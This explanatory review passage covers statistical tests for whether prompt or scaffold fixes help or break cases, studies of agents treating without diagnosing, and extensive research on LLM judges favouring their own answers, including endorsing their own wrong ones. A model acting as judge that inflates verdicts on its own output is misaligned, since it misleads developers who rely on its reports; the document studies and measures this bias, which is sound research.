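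$$p = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{c} \binom{b+c}{k} \frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}$$

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The sum gives the probability of $c$ or fewer broken cases, and the factor of 2 allows for an equally uneven split in the other direction. $p$ is about 0.01 for the first prompt above and 0.28 for the second.

In the word-sorting investigation, EvalRx's fix corrected 22 answers and broke 5. If each of these 27 changes had been equally likely to be a correction or a break, all $2^{27}$ (about 134 million) possible sequences would be equally likely. Of these, 101,584 have five or fewer breaks, a probability of 0.00076. Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.0015.

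The table applies the same test to three cases that Liu and colleagues describe in detail. These cases used Antigravity as the agent, so the gains should not be compared with the main results from Claude Code. The accuracies and counts imply test sets of about 125 to 128 examples, and the last two columns are calculated from those sizes.

| Task and target model | Accuracy before and after | Fixed | Broken | p-value | Correct answers lost |
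| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChartQA, Gemma-4-E2B | 49.2% to 79.7% | 45 | 6 | 0.00000002 | 6 of 63 |
| Word sorting, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 12.0% to 25.6% | 22 | 5 | 0.0015 | 5 of 15 |
| MMAU (audio questions), Gemma-4-E2B | 43.0% to 60.2% | 30 | 8 | 0.0005 | 8 of 55 |

None of these gains is likely to be due to chance. But the word-sorting fix, which more than doubled accuracy, also made a third of the previously correct answers wrong, five in all. Some of those five may have changed by chance, since one of the supported hypotheses was that this model's output is unstable. A developer should still read all five before adopting the fix.

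The test is fair only on cases that weren't chosen because the model failed them. If a developer reruns the model on 50 tickets it has just failed, the test can't show whether the fix breaks cases that used to pass, and a few tickets will pass through random variation alone. Scores can change even when the prompt doesn't. In *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026), one search on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, ended with the prompt it had started with. That prompt scored 65.3% in one set of three runs and 66.4% in another.

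Counts of fixed and broken cases miss those that go from one wrong answer to another. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) compares two interventions on tool-using models. The first fixed 40 cases and broke none, while the second fixed 41 and broke two. On the error they were meant to correct, the first moved 52 cases away from the original wrong answer, but 14 of these ended up at a different wrong answer. The second moved 58, of which 21 ended up at a different wrong answer. The differences between the two interventions were not statistically significant, but with both, more than a quarter of the changed answers were still wrong.

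### When the fix works but the explanation fails

The MMAU case best shows the difference between a diagnosis and a fix, because EvalRx found a fix that worked without finding a cause. The agent had three hypotheses about why Gemma-4-E2B was getting audio questions wrong. One was that the model guessed from the wording of the question instead of relying on the recording. The frozen test refuted this, and the tests of the other two were inconclusive. The agent still drew on those two to build a scaffold that has the model verify its answer before committing to it, and accuracy rose by 17 points.

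This fix should fail under the acceptance rule because no hypothesis passed, so $\text{Verify}(h)$ is 0. Liu and colleagues rightly report it as an empirical repair with an unresolved mechanism. A developer might still reasonably want to use it, because a second look at an answer can catch many kinds of error, whatever their causes. The missing explanation would matter more later, for instance if the developer replaced the target model and needed to know whether the scaffold was still worth using.

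Passing the rule also doesn't prove that a fix works for the reason in the contract. The rule tests the hypothesis and the fix separately, so both can pass without being connected. On ChartQA, one supported hypothesis was that the model makes calculation errors, but the successful fix has it transcribe the chart and zoom in. Better transcription may well prevent some calculation errors, but the fix may have helped mainly with misread labels. A developer could check whether the gains were concentrated in the questions that require calculation. Liu and colleagues caution that a statistically supported association may not be a complete causal explanation.

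In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents find a working fix without the right explanation. The agents studied simulated organisms, each with 20 invented genes, three external signals, three visible traits and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent could run up to 31 experiments in which it raised, lowered or blocked genes or switched on signals. It then had to name the fault before trying a treatment, so it could not invent a diagnosis to match a treatment that had worked.

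All seven language models they tested were better at treating than at diagnosing. These are average scores over 20 organisms for some of them, together with a simple program that blocks each gene once:

| Agent | Diagnosis | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 65% |
| Simple program | 10% | 70% |

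Treatment is easier because a change further along the chain of genes can compensate for a fault without removing it. The simple program achieved 70% without reasoning about causes, so a successful treatment is very weak evidence that the agent understood the organism. Newer models may well diagnose better, and Gogleva and colleagues do not claim that the same rates hold in real biology.

They also investigated where the reasoning went wrong. In 53 of 60 organisms, the available experiments could identify the fault. In some cases, other faults could also explain the initial symptoms, but an experiment could rule them out. Agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of these sessions, usually long before they had to answer. Yet they named the right fault in only 30% of the sessions in which they ran one.

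Gogleva and colleagues then gave models the complete record of an investigation and two candidate causes. When the record included what each cause predicted for every experiment, the models chose the right cause 88% to 100% of the time. When they had to work out the predictions themselves, their accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%. The models were much better at comparing predictions with results than at deriving the predictions.

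This is a problem for hypothesis contracts, because the agent that writes one has to derive a prediction from its own explanation. If it derives the wrong prediction, freezing the contract preserves the mistake, and a true explanation could fail its test or a false one could pass. For important diagnoses, it would be sensible to have a person check that the expected direction follows from the claim and that a rival explanation predicts something different.

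Gogleva and colleagues also found that agents named the right fault in 71% of sessions in which they had pushed the faulty component both up and down, but in only 4% of sessions in which they had pushed it one way. This may be partly because agents test a cause more thoroughly when they already suspect it. But the method is easy to copy. At the support desk, the developer could move late deadlines to the first sentence and early deadlines to the last. If position is the cause, omissions should fall when deadlines move to the first sentence and rise when they move to the last.

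Grading a fix and its explanation separately can keep a working fix from passing as an explanation. *ACED-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated systems, compares a fix's improvement with that of the best fix found by a search with full access to the simulation. If the best fix would raise the expected result from 40 to 80, one that raises it to 70 scores 0.75, and one that lowers it scores 0. A separate score covers the agent's causal account, including which variables it identified as decoys and whether it gave the right direction for each control. The benchmark accepts an answer only if the fix scores at least 0.9 and the account at least 0.8. This is practical in a simulation whose designers know the true cause, but nobody has such an answer key for a real language model.

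A correct explanation may also make a fix better. In *BenchTrace* (2026), agents that detected a failure, located the step and correctly diagnosed the cause were significantly more likely to avoid it on a later test. Agents that located the step without the right diagnosis tended to do worse. These are correlations, and failures that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to avoid.

### Searching without a diagnosis

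Liu and colleagues did not compare EvalRx with a search that skips the diagnosis, so its gains of 1.4 to 10.9 points could come mostly from having a strong agent try several sensible fixes rather than from the diagnosis. In such a search, an agent would use the same number of model calls as EvalRx to try out fixes and keep whichever worked best. Liu and colleagues list this comparison, with matched budgets, as future work.

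The closest evidence is mixed. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, ran a matched comparison on computer programs that had failed their tests. For each program, a model got 16 attempts at each of three approaches:

- write a new program from scratch, without seeing the failed one
- rewrite only the lines that the tests implicated most strongly
- rewrite an equally long stretch of code chosen at random, as a placebo

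The placebo tests whether the edit's location matters or any small edit would do. Across 177 failed programs and three models, fresh attempts solved 40 that targeted edits did not, and the reverse was true of only three (paired test, p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹). Targeted edits beat the placebo by 11 to 1, but the advantage was not clear in any single model. Fresh attempts did clearly better than targeted edits in two of the three models and in a fourth that Jha tested separately.

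Knowing from the tests where the fault lay therefore helped less than starting again. One reason is that in 49% of the targeted attempts, the model wrote back exactly the lines it had been asked to replace. Widening the edit mostly stopped this, but fresh attempts still did better. Targeted edits used about 22 tokens (pieces of text) each, compared with 371 for a fresh attempt, but a single fresh attempt succeeded more often than 16 targeted ones combined.

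These were single functions and classes, which a model can rewrite in seconds. Starting again is much less attractive when the failed work is a long run by several agents. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan et al., 2026), which Jha cites, found the opposite result for such runs. Interventions aimed at the symptoms repaired 20% of 536 failed runs, while running the system again repaired 7%. Jha's experiment also tested only the location of a fault, whereas EvalRx's agent proposes a cause. Neither result therefore settles what EvalRx's diagnoses contribute.

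Zhou and Cheng studied a case closer to the support desk, a search for better prompts similar to GEPA's. They varied what the proposer could read and ran each version for 20 rounds on each of five benchmarks. A proposer that read only failures raised accuracy on held-out questions by 8.0 points on average, compared with 1.4 points for one that saw no examples.

Only part of that difference seems to come from reading failures, because the second version also did not test new prompts on a few examples before going further. When Zhou and Cheng added that step, the proposer that saw no examples gained 4.5 points, so testing the prompts accounts for a good part of the difference. Most of the rest comes from one set of math problems, where reading failures raised accuracy from 34.0% to 67.7%. On the other four benchmarks, the proposer that read failures gained 1.5 points on average, and the one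 that saw none but had its prompts tested gained 2.5. These averages come from one search per benchmark with a single small model, and the versions did not all use the same amount of computation, so the ranking could easily change.

Developers of prompt-search methods can also be wrong about why their methods work. Several call a written criticism of a prompt a "textual gradient", by analogy with the mathematical gradient that gives the direction in which to adjust a model's weights during training. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* that these methods often improve performance, but that the analogy does not accurately explain how they behave.

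## Telling self-preference apart from deserved preference

Counting the cases a fix repaired and the cases it broke shows whether the fix worked, but only if the verdicts are right. A judge may be too generous to output it wrote itself.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others. A model that writes better summaries than its rivals ought to pick its own more often, and that preference is deserved. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate the two by treating the score that judge $A$ gives to response $r$ as a sum:

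$$S_A(r) \approx Q(r) + b_A(r)$$

$Q$ is the true quality of the response and $b_A$ is the judge's bias. Self-preference means that $b_A$ is higher for the judge's own responses than for other models' responses. Nobody can observe $Q$ directly, so every measurement needs a substitute for it, and much of the disagreement about self-preference comes from the choice of substitute.

Suppose two models each answer 200 questions about support tickets, such as the date by which a customer needs a repair, and exactly one of them is right on each question. One of the two models then judges which answer is better:

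| | Judge picks its own answer | Judge picks the rival's answer | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's own answer is right | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Rival's answer is right | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

### Win rates and gold judgments

The simplest measure is the raw win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer. Here it is 140 out of 200, or 70%. That would be evidence of self-preference only if the two models were equally good. But the judge's own answer was right 120 times, so a perfect judge would have picked it 60% of the time. In practice, raw win rates largely reflect ability. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that across 11 judges, the models that did better on a task also picked their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82.

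In a 2023 study of model judges, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues compared the win rate each model gave itself with the one human raters gave it. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than the humans did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. But both judges also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. Because the data were limited and the differences small, Zheng and colleagues said they could not determine whether the models were biased toward their own answers.

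*Beyond the Surface* develops this comparison into the DBG score, the difference between a possibly biased judge and a "gold" judge:

$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$\delta$ is the quality of the judge's own answer minus the quality of the rival's, $b$ is the judge's bias, and $\sigma$ converts their sum into the probability that the judge picks its own answer. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all questions. The score is therefore the win rate the judge gives itself minus the win rate an unbiased judge would give it. In the ticket example, it is 70% − 60%, or 10 percentage points.

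Chen, Wang and colleagues combined the verdicts of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 into a gold verdict. In one comparison, Qwen2.5 72B picked its own answers over those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time. The gold verdict favored Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had, if anything, underrated its own work. Llama picked Qwen's answers in 50.0% of the same pairs, so comparing Qwen's verdicts with Llama's alone would have made Qwen seem to favor itself slightly.

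This method assumes that the gold judges are unbiased or that their biases cancel out. Humans compared 100 pairs of answers from a large and a small Llama model and preferred the large model's answer in 63. The gold judges preferred it in 66, but they agreed with the humans on only 74 of the pairs. The disagreements nearly canceled out in the totals, but they might not for two models of similar ability.

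The score also depends on how evenly matched the models are. With a bias of $b = 0.5$, a judge whose answers deserve to win half the time scores about 12 points. If its answers deserve to win 95% of the time, the same bias gives a score of only about 2 points, because the judge would pick its own answers nearly every time even without the bias.

A bigger problem is that a judge can get a high score by being bad at judging. A judge that picks at random chooses its own answer half the time. If its answers deserve to win only 8% of the time, its DBG score is 42 points, even though it has no preference for its own work. Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model, scored 41.7 points against Llama 3.1 70B, while Qwen2.5 14B scored only 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that developers should use larger models as judges to avoid bias. That is probably good advice for accuracy, but the small model may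 have scored high because it was guessing.

### Separating favoritism from leniency

Judges also differ from humans in how generous they are and in how much they let quality affect a score. Suppose the judge in the ticket example scores all 400 answers from 0 to 1, and its scores average out like this:

| | Judge's own answers | Rival's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers | 0.90 | 0.80 |
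| Wrong answers | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| All answers | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The judge scores its own answers 0.10 higher than the rival's, among both right answers and wrong ones. Comparing its average scores with an answer key hides this. The key would give 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, for averages of 0.60 for the judge and 0.40 for the rival. The judge inflates its own average by 0.14 and the rival's by 0.16, so it appears to favor the rival slightly. This happens because it gives wrong answers too much credit, and the rival has more of them.

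In Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, the solution is a regression, which estimates these effects together:

$$\tilde{S} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j \cdot \text{own} + \lambda_{F(j)} \cdot \text{family} + \eta_d + \varepsilon$$

$\tilde{S}$ is the score from judge $j$, and $S$ is a reference score for the same answer, usually from humans. The other terms are:

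- $\alpha$ is a baseline shared by all judges, and $\delta_j$ is how lenient or strict this judge is.
- $\beta_j$ is how strongly the judge's scores follow the reference.
- $\gamma_j$ is self-bias. It applies only when the judge wrote the answer, so that "own" equals 1.
- $\lambda_{F(j)}$ is family bias, which applies when another model from the judge's family wrote the answer.
- $\eta_d$ adjusts for the quality being scored, such as helpfulness or conciseness, and $\varepsilon$ is random error.

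In the example, $\beta_j$ is 0.4 and $\gamma_j$ is 0.10. The judge scores its own answers 0.18 higher on average than the rival's. The difference in quality accounts for 0.08 of this (0.4 times the 0.2 difference in accuracy), and self-bias accounts for the remaining 0.10.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied the regression to 5,364 answers from nine models. Three human raters and the nine models scored the answers on up to six qualities. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, mainly for faithfulness to the source text. The GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

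The models' scores differed little, with most averages between 0.90 and 1.0. The self-bias was also small, but it was about as large as the 0.02 gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so it could reverse their ranking.

The regression assumes that, apart from self-bias, judges and humans have the same preferences, for example about style. If a judge likes bullet points more than humans do and also writes more of them, the extra points it gives itself will look like self-bias. Noise in the human scores can also inflate the estimate of self-bias, because a judge may recognize real quality in its own answers that the raters missed. The findings still held in several checks, including one that controlled for length and one that replaced the human scores with scores from models in other families.

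### Tasks with checkable answers

On math problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, researchers can replace human ratings with a checker. Chen, Wei and colleagues had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on such tasks, in both orders. To separate deserved from undeserved choices, they used only the questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly, and computed two shares:

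$$\text{legitimate share} = \frac{\text{own answer picked and right}}{\text{own answer picked}} \qquad \text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{own answer picked but wrong}}{\text{own answer wrong}}$$

In the ticket example, the legitimate share is 108 out of 140 (77%), and the harmful rate is 32 out of 80 (40%).

Strong models had a high legitimate share but also a high harmful rate. When Qwen2.5 72B picked its own answer to a math problem, it was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be high because the model is seldom wrong. If a judge answers 190 of 200 questions correctly and picks its own answer on all of those and on 8 of the other 10, it is right in 96% of the cases where it picks itself, yet it has endorsed 80% of its errors. An evaluation loop is meant to find those ten errors,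 so the harmful rate matters more there than the legitimate share.

An answer key shows which answer is better, but a high harmful rate can still have a cause other than self-preference. A model that gets a math problem wrong often lacks the knowledge to recognize the right solution, so it might have picked a wrong answer whichever model wrote it.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation directly. They started by splitting the difference between a judge's win rate for itself and the correct one into two parts:

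$$\text{bias} = (1-a)\,h - a\,(1-\ell)$$

Here $a$ is how often the judge's own answer is the better one, $h$ is the harmful rate, and $\ell$ is how often the judge picks its own answer when it is better. In the ticket example, $\ell$ is 108 out of 120, or 0.9, so the bias is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10. The judge picks its own answer when it is worse in 16% of all comparisons, and fails to pick it when it is better in 6%. A judge could make many errors of both kinds and still have a net bias of zero, so Roytburg and colleagues concentrated on the first kind.

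For each question on which the judge's answer lost to the rival's, they found another model whose answer had also lost to the rival's. They then replaced the judge's answer with that model's answer and asked the judge to choose again. If $s_J(x, y)$ is the probability that judge $J$ votes for $x$ over $y$, the measure is

$$T = \mathbb{E}\left[s_J(o_J, o_R) - s_J(o_K, o_R)\right]$$

where $o_J$ is the judge's own losing answer, $o_K$ is the other model's losing answer and $o_R$ is the rival's better one. The question and the better answer stay the same, so a judge that is merely confused should vote for the two losing answers about equally often.

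Suppose the ticket judge picks its own wrong answers 40% of the time and another model's wrong answers 34% of the time, a difference of 6 points. About 27 of the 32 votes for its own wrong answers would have gone to another model's wrong answers too, so authorship might explain only about five. Even if all five changed verdicts favored the judge, the paired test from the previous section would give a p-value of 0.06. A developer who started with a raw win rate of 70% would still not know whether the judge had any self-preference.

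Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons, and found that self-preference shrank by 89.6% on average. In 44% of the combinations of model and task, the judge either showed no preference for its own losing answers or was biased against them. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

The average hides large differences between judges. It also includes judges whose estimates fell below zero, which count as reductions of more than 100%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, the excess grew with model size in both the Qwen and Llama families:

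| Judge | Votes for its own wrong answer (%) | Excess over another model's wrong answer (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.8 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 60.0 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.6 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7 | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.8 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4 | 23.3 |

Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 72B both voted for their own wrong answers more than half the time. The 3B model voted for other models' wrong answers at nearly the same rate, but the 72B model voted for them much less often.

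The swap also makes Qwen2.5 0.5B, the tiny judge with the DBG score of 41.7, look unbiased. When Roytburg and colleagues reused the answers from that study, the judge voted for its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and for other models' inferior answers 50.0% of the time, so it was effectively choosing at random. Qwen2.5 14B, whose DBG score was only 2.1, looked more biased, with an excess of 9.2 points.

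The main difficulty is finding a fair replacement for the judge's own answer. The replacement also has to lose to the rival's answer, but it could still be much better or worse than the judge's. This might explain some of the negative results. When GPT-4 judged news summaries, it voted for other models' losing summaries about 20 points more often than for its own. But the replacements came from later models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose summaries may have lost more narrowly than GPT-4's.

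A judge may also pick its own wrong answer because it believes the answer, whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only replacements that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge. For Qwen2.5 32B, the average excess hardly changed (11.8 points, compared with 11.6 for all replacements), so agreement with the final answer doesn't seem to explain the excess. The results for some other models changed by several points, but the overall pattern was similar. The evidence for the largest models is also limited because they made few errors, with Qwen2.5 72B giving only 20 wrong answers on the math set.

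One proposed remedy is to have judges reason step by step before giving a verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges then picked their own wrong answers less often, but with the swap, the benefit was inconsistent. Llama 3.3 70B's excess on MMLU was 9.7 points with reasoning and 23.3 without, but Qwen2.5 7B's excess on math was 18.9 with reasoning and 9.4 without. Reasoning may make a judge more accurate overall without making it treat its own errors the same way as other models' errors.

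### Do checkable criteria remove the bias?

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins tested whether a precise rubric keeps a judge from favoring its own output. They used 12 models as both writers and judges, on criteria that a program could verify. Some criteria came from IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions such as "no commas". Others came from LiveCodeBench, where the judge had to decide whether code would pass each test in a series.

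For each judge, they measured how often it passed output that had actually failed a criterion, and computed a ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{share of failures passed, own output}}{\text{average share of failures passed, unrelated models' output}}$$

A lenient judge passes too many failures from every model, so its ratio stays near 1. A ratio above 1 means the judge is more lenient toward its own output.

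Precise criteria did not remove the bias. On the coding tests, most judges had ratios clearly above 1, and GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. On IFEval, nearly all the ratios were above 1, but the effect was statistically clear for only two judges. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts right. A judge can be this accurate and still have a high ratio. If it wrongly passes 1 in 200 failures from other models and 20 in 200 of its own, its ratio is 20, even though it catches 90% of its own failures.

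Strong models may also make subtler mistakes that are harder for any judge to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them and recomputed the ratios within each group. If subtle mistakes were the whole explanation, the ratios should have fallen to about 1.

| Judge | All programs | 50–60% accuracy (hardest to judge) | 60–70% | 70–80% | 80–90% |
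| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 13.7 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 6.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

GPT-5's ratio fell but stayed far above 1 in three of the four groups. GPT-oss 120B, an open-weight model from the same developer, had a ratio close to 1 on the hardest programs, so subtle errors may well explain much of its apparent bias there. The uncertainty is large in many of these groups.

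The bias also appeared on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored its own output about 5 points too high out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B scored its own about 11 points too high. The Llama judges were stricter with their own output than with other models'. When Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on only the criteria both had failed, GPT-5 was still 1.46 times as likely to pass itself as to pass Claude. This resembles the swap, since both outputs fall short of the same criterion. But HealthBench has no answer key for these outputs, so the reference was a majority vote of five models, and the panel may have been wrong about some of GPT-5's failures.

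On IFEval, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two outputs than when they checked criteria one at a time, perhaps because judges recognize their own text more easily in a direct comparison. A majority vote among five judges from different families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's code from about 20 to 4, but it did not eliminate the bias, partly because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. More reasoning did not reduce the bias. High reasoning effort raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval from 84% to 92%, but it also raised the model's ratio from 1.0 to 1.6.

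A developer with criteria this precise could usually use a program instead of a judge. The experiments matter more for criteria that no program can check, such as whether a reply to a worried patient is clear. Judges that favor their own output even when the right verdict is a matter of fact are unlikely to be fairer on these more subjective criteria.

### Are stronger models fairer?

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared 20 models on 100 everyday requests without using human ratings. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then judged pairs of equally good answers in both orders. Its self-preference was

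$$\beta = \rho - \rho_{\text{null}}$$

where $\rho$ is how often it picked its own answer in both orders. For $\rho_{\text{null}}$, the model judged pairs of other models' answers, one of which Yang and colleagues had designated as the target, and $\rho_{\text{null}}$ is how often it picked the target in both orders.

The results went in both directions. Eight models favored themselves significantly and nine significantly favored others:

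| Judge | Picked its own answer (%) | Picked the target answer (%) | Self-preference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1 | 43.4 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6 | 34.1 | 22.6 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3 | 33.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 | 42.2 | −22.9 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are not reliably fairer and sometimes show more self-preference. For example, LongCat-Flash-Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are both capable models, yet they are at opposite extremes in the table. But a score near zero does not always indicate a fair judge. Llama 3.2 3B almost never picked the same answer in both orders, even when neither answer was its own, so its score probably reflects inconsistent judgments rather than fairness.

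The pairs may also be less equal than the method assumes. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they rated the same answer, which is more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. In a sample chosen to be difficult, human judgments of whether two answers were equally good matched the automatic ones for about 80% of pairs. Yang and colleagues tried margins from 0 to 0.75 and reached the same main conclusions, but changing the margin would not correct a mistake that both scoring models make.

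Another problem is that the baseline does not remove preferences about style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. A judge that always picks the longer answer, and writes longer answers than any other model, would pick its own answer every time. When it judges two other models' answers, the target is the longer one only half the time, so the baseline is 50%. Its measured self-preference is then 50 points, even though its choices don't depend on who wrote the answers. Some of the large positive and negative values may therefore reflect a match or mismatch between the style a model prefers and the style it writes in.

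To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues propose having the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, so that a familiar style can influence one choice without deciding all of them. The answer that wins at least three of the five is the overall winner. They report that this reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average among the strongly biased models. A reduction of that size would still leave LongCat-Flash-Chat at about 21 points. The baseline had the judge score each answer alone, while the new method has it compare two answers side by side, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from splitting up the decision.

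Whether stronger models are fairer judges depends a lot on what a study counts. They make fewer mistakes, so they have fewer chances to favor their own wrong answers, and measures that average over all comparisons tend to make them look fairer. But when they do make a mistake, they seem more likely to judge it favorably. The size trend in the swap results, the 86% harmful rate for Qwen2.5 72B, and GPT-5's high ratio on code all suggest this. A developer choosing a judge would probably still do better overall with the stronger model, but shouldn't rely on it to find its own errors.

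### How much of the bias is real?

The swap is the strongest evidence that reported self-preference is mostly uncertainty. Roytburg and colleagues also found that a judge was about as unsure when it compared the rival's answer with its own losing answer as when it compared the rival's answer with another model's losing answer. In 41 of 56 experiments, judges were less decisive on questions they had got wrong than on those they had got right, as one would expect if many votes for their own errors were guesses. Chae and colleagues found that preference for unlabeled work vanished under statistical controls, which fits the same explanation.

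However, some self-preference has remained after every control so far. It persisted in the larger Qwen and Llama models after the swap, in GPT-5 after Pombal and colleagues controlled for how hard its failures were to judge, and in the regression that accounted for leniency and quality. Roytburg and colleagues do not dispute that self-preference exists, but they caution that what is left might come from other artifacts of their experiments.

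These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different judges. Most of the judges in the swap were open-weight models from 2024 with 72 billion parameters or fewer, and many were small enough that they may have been guessing. Pombal and colleagues included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If weak judges guess and strong judges defend their mistakes, both findings could be right, and the average reduction of 89.6% would be weak evidence about the judges developers use today. Running the swap on current models would test this, but it would require many hard questions because these models make few errors on the older benchmarks.

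The cause of a wrong verdict matters less to someone who needs to know whether a particular answer is right. The ticket judge approved 32 of its own wrong answers, and the customers got the wrong date in all 32 cases, whatever the cause. The cause matters much more for ranking models, because a judge that misses every model's errors equally often gives no model an advantage. It also matters for choosing a remedy. Replacing the ticket judge with an equally unsure model from another developer would prevent about five of the 32 bad verdicts. The other 27 would probably remain unless the judge had a reference answer or a checker replaced it.

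## Why judges favour their own text, and what reduces it

A few of a judge's verdicts are wrong because they depend on who wrote the answer. The judge might recognise its own writing, favour any text it finds predictable, react to a label that names the author, or have learned the same preferences as the author in training. Researchers have tested all four explanations. Each suggests a different remedy, so a developer needs to know the cause to prevent these errors.

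Any explanation has to allow for large differences between judges, since many of the models that Yang and colleagues tested favored other models' answers. It is also unclear how much bias remains to be explained. Roytburg and colleagues write in the abstract of their conference paper that the results that stay significant under their test cover 89.6% of the total self-preference, which is hard to reconcile with an average reduction of 89.6%.

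### Recognizing its own writing

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues tested whether models favor their own summaries because they recognize them. Recognition here means only telling one's own text from other text, which doesn't require a concept of self. The researchers took 1,000 articles from each of two news collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, with summaries by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and human writers. Each judge model was given an article with two summaries, one of them its own. In separate prompts, the researchers asked it which summary was better and which it had written. They scored both answers from 0 to 1 using the probability the model gave to each choice, averaged over both orders of the summaries.

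Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time, while Llama 2 could tell its summaries only from human ones. They then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, and after 500 examples both models were right more than 90% of the time. The better a version recognized its summaries, the more strongly it favored them. This relationship was roughly linear, and it held when the training articles came from one news collection and the test articles from the other.

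This is stronger evidence than a correlation among models without this training, because the researchers changed the models' ability to recognise their own text and found that their preference for it changed too. They also ruled out better writing after training as the reason for the extra preference, since judges on average slightly preferred the summaries the models had written before training.

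But training can change more than recognition. As a control, Panickssery and colleagues trained other versions on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and found the same relationship between recognition and preference. Some other property could therefore affect both. If GPT-3.5 writes longer summaries than the other models, a version that has learned to pick the longer summary will pick its own whether it is asked which summary is better or which one it wrote. Panickssery and colleagues reply that length may be one of the cues a model uses to recognize its text, which would make length part of the explanation. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Training for recognition also made the models more decisive in general, which could push both the recognition and preference scores away from 0.5.

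Panickssery and colleagues call their results initial evidence and don't claim to have proved that recognition causes the preference. They had no human ratings of the summaries, so they could not tell how much of the preference was deserved. It is also unclear whether a model's verdict on a particular summary depends on recognizing it. On XSUM, the correlation between recognizing a summary and preferring it rose from 0.41 to 0.74 in GPT-3.5 after the training, but fell from 0.73 to 0.58 in Llama 2.

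### Disguising the author

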